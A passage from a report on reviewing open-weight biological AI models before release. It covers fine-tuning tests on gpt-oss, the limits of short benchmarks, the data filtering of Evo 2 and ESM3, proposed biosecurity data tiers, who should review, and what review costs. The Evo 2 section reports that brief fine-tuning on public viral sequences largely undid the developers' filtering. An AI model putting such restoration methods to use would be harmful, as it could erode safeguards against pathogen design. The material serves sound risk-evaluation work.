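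The fine-tuned scores could also be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and gave the model only simple tools. They also didn't try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. A well-funded attacker might do better on all three counts, so the test, like a failed privacy attack, may understate what an attacker could achieve.

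Short tests also add uncertainty. If a model answers half of n questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is about 98/√n percentage points. OpenAI's troubleshooting test has 52 questions, so the margin is 14 points if the model answers each question once. Reducing it to three points would take nearly 1,100 questions. Comparing two models on the same questions is usually more precise, but a reviewer still couldn't learn much from a three-point difference on 52 questions.

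The tests can also overstate the danger. Most of them use harmless questions about laboratory skills, and good written answers don't prove that a novice could do the work. Wallace and colleagues also couldn't give the rival open models the same training, so they probably underestimated those models and exaggerated the gap. That error is tolerable when the conclusion is that a release adds little risk, but it would matter more if a reviewer used the exaggerated gap to refuse a hospital's model.

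No test covers everything that could happen after release. Recipients can train the weights on new data, combine them with better software, or apply methods invented after the review. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting after any material change in a model's training, tools or mode of release. A secure environment could act on the new result only if it still hosted the model.

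### A genome model trained without certain viruses

Some developers try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model from the start. Evo 2, a model with public weights, learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who was involved in the work, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Bioinfohazards* that the model then performed effectively at random on the excluded viruses.

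The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, trained one version with viral proteins and one without. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that the version without them did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. This is the same kind of comparison as the EDPB's between models trained with and without one person's records, except that it leaves out a whole category of data.

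The harder question for a reviewer is whether further training restores what the developers left out. One measure of this is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a sequence. If the model gives the correct letter at position j a probability of p_j, the perplexity over L letters is

exp(−(1/L) Σ ln p_j)

DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses uniformly at random has a perplexity of four. A model that always assigns the correct letter a probability of 50 percent has a perplexity of two.

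In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. When the test virus was a close relative of those in the training data, the model's perplexity fell to the level of harmless DNA it had seen in its original training. Reaching that level took less than one hour of processor time. The results were much weaker for more distant relatives. In one family of viruses, perplexity fell by about 20 percent but stayed above that of the harmless DNA, and in another it didn't fall significantly.

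The team also checked whether the model could rank mutations by their effect on a virus, as measured in laboratory experiments. On a scale where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect ranking, fine-tuning raised its average score from 0.034 to 0.164. That approached the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses, so the filter had lost most of its effect on this measure. But 0.164 is a poor score, corresponding to less than 3 percent of the variation in the rankings. The experiment shows that the filter was fragile, but not that either model could design a dangerous virus.

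Wei and colleagues found further signs of hidden ability without fine-tuning Evo 2. A simple statistical model fitted to Evo 2's internal calculations predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A reviewer who looked only at Evo 2's ordinary output would have missed this ability.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* summarises a separate experiment in which a group including several of the paper's authors fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting human viruses that were not in the new training data, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

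Filtering training data may work better in other models. Wei and colleagues cite research on language models in which filtering sometimes withstood further hostile training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological training data, but Wallace and colleagues saw no effect on the model's biology scores compared with a similar model trained on the full amount. A developer's statement that the base model was not trained on certain data is useful background for a reviewer, but it can't replace an attempt to restore the ability.

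### Tiers for biological data

Further training needs data, so another approach is to control the most hazardous data. In *Science* on February 5, 2026, Doni Bloomfield, James Black, Oliver Crook and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by an overlapping group, gives the details:

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access |
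|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed accounts and usage logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread and cross between species | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, with secure environments |
| 4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Advance screening, with secure environments |

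Pannu, the *Science* article's senior author, guesses that about 99 percent of biological data would stay at level 0, though nobody has counted. She also told The Cognitive Revolution that anyone sharing a model trained on level 3 and 4 data should do so only securely. Publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of restricting the data.

The companion paper's ban on exporting the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard material follows the same reasoning. The paper also suggests that a secure environment could specify which safety evaluations a researcher must complete before taking a model out, and which safeguards she must use afterwards. This suggestion presumably applies to models trained on less hazardous data. It is the closest published proposal to a capability test at an airlock, but it doesn't name the tests or set a pass mark, and nobody appears to have tried it.

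The controls would cover only newly created data. Wei and colleagues took their virus sequences from a public repository, so the proposal would not have prevented their experiment. The proposal should do more against models that need new, expensive laboratory measurements linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and spread, and that the tiers would need revision if models can learn enough from such ordinary data.

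That would probably mean restricting more data, but the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that keeping large amounts of data out of AI training is impractical and more likely to hinder research. The narrow version of the tiers largely avoids this objection, but it leaves more data available for training.

### Who would judge, and how quickly

Published proposals differ on who should make the decision. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports an earlier call for governments to evaluate models before release if they were trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models, lead on setting thresholds and documenting test methods. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends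 an outside audit for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* calls for a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor dependent on the agency that funds them. Under its plan, an independent board would write the rules for data and handle the most worrying experiments. Researchers would classify their own data first, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The paper includes the deadline and the appeal because NIH committees can take months to decide on access to genomic data, and researchers have found it difficult or impossible to challenge their decisions. A review of derived weights would need a deadline and an appeal for the same reasons.

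A deadline may still be too slow in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, 2020, and that vaccine developers were working from such genome data before anyone declared a pandemic. The *Science* proposal allows experts to lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 a panel would have had to recognise the outbreak's importance before its scale was clear, and it might not have met yet.

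Other proposals rely less on judging the model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) matches checks on users to the tool's risk level. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains that the framework favours query services over releasing weights. *Know your scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for users and that hosts watch for suspicious patterns over time, because screening a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient. These measures resemble "safe people" and "safe settings" in the Five Safes. They would reduce the number of models that need an exit test, but they don't cover cases where a researcher has a good reason to take a model out.

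### What one review would cost

No published figure covers the full cost of a worst-case review. The gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars, but OpenAI did not say what its own work cost. To match that attacker, a reviewer would need similar resources, as well as training methods that few secure environments have.

Smaller models need much less computing. Wei and colleagues' longest reported run on mutation effects took 28.9 hours of processor time. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $87, excluding failed attempts, staff and test preparation.

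Expert time may be harder to find than computing power. For the troubleshooting test alone, specialists submitted more than 100 laboratory protocols they had used, and OpenAI kept 52 after quality checks. Twelve people with relevant doctorates and laboratory experience then answered the questions to provide a human baseline. A secure environment could reuse such a test if its owner agreed, but somebody would have to keep the questions secret and replace them as models improved.

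A developer could run the full worst-case test once for each base model instead of repeating it for every derived version. If the base model fails, no merged or fully fine-tuned version should go to outsiders, whatever data the hospital trained it on. Adapters for approved users could get a shorter test that compares the base model's answers with and without the adapter. They would get a full review only if the scores rose or the training data covered a hazardous subject. Nobody has measured how many dangerous adapters the shorter test would miss.

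Hosting a model instead of releasing it would avoid some of this work, but not the expense. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes secure environments with enough computing power for AI training as expensive, and proposes that Congress fund a shared platform, with user fees to help run it. Academic incentives are another obstacle, which money alone wouldn't remove. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* reports that university promotion committees took years to start crediting open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a model released under managed access as a comparable achievement.
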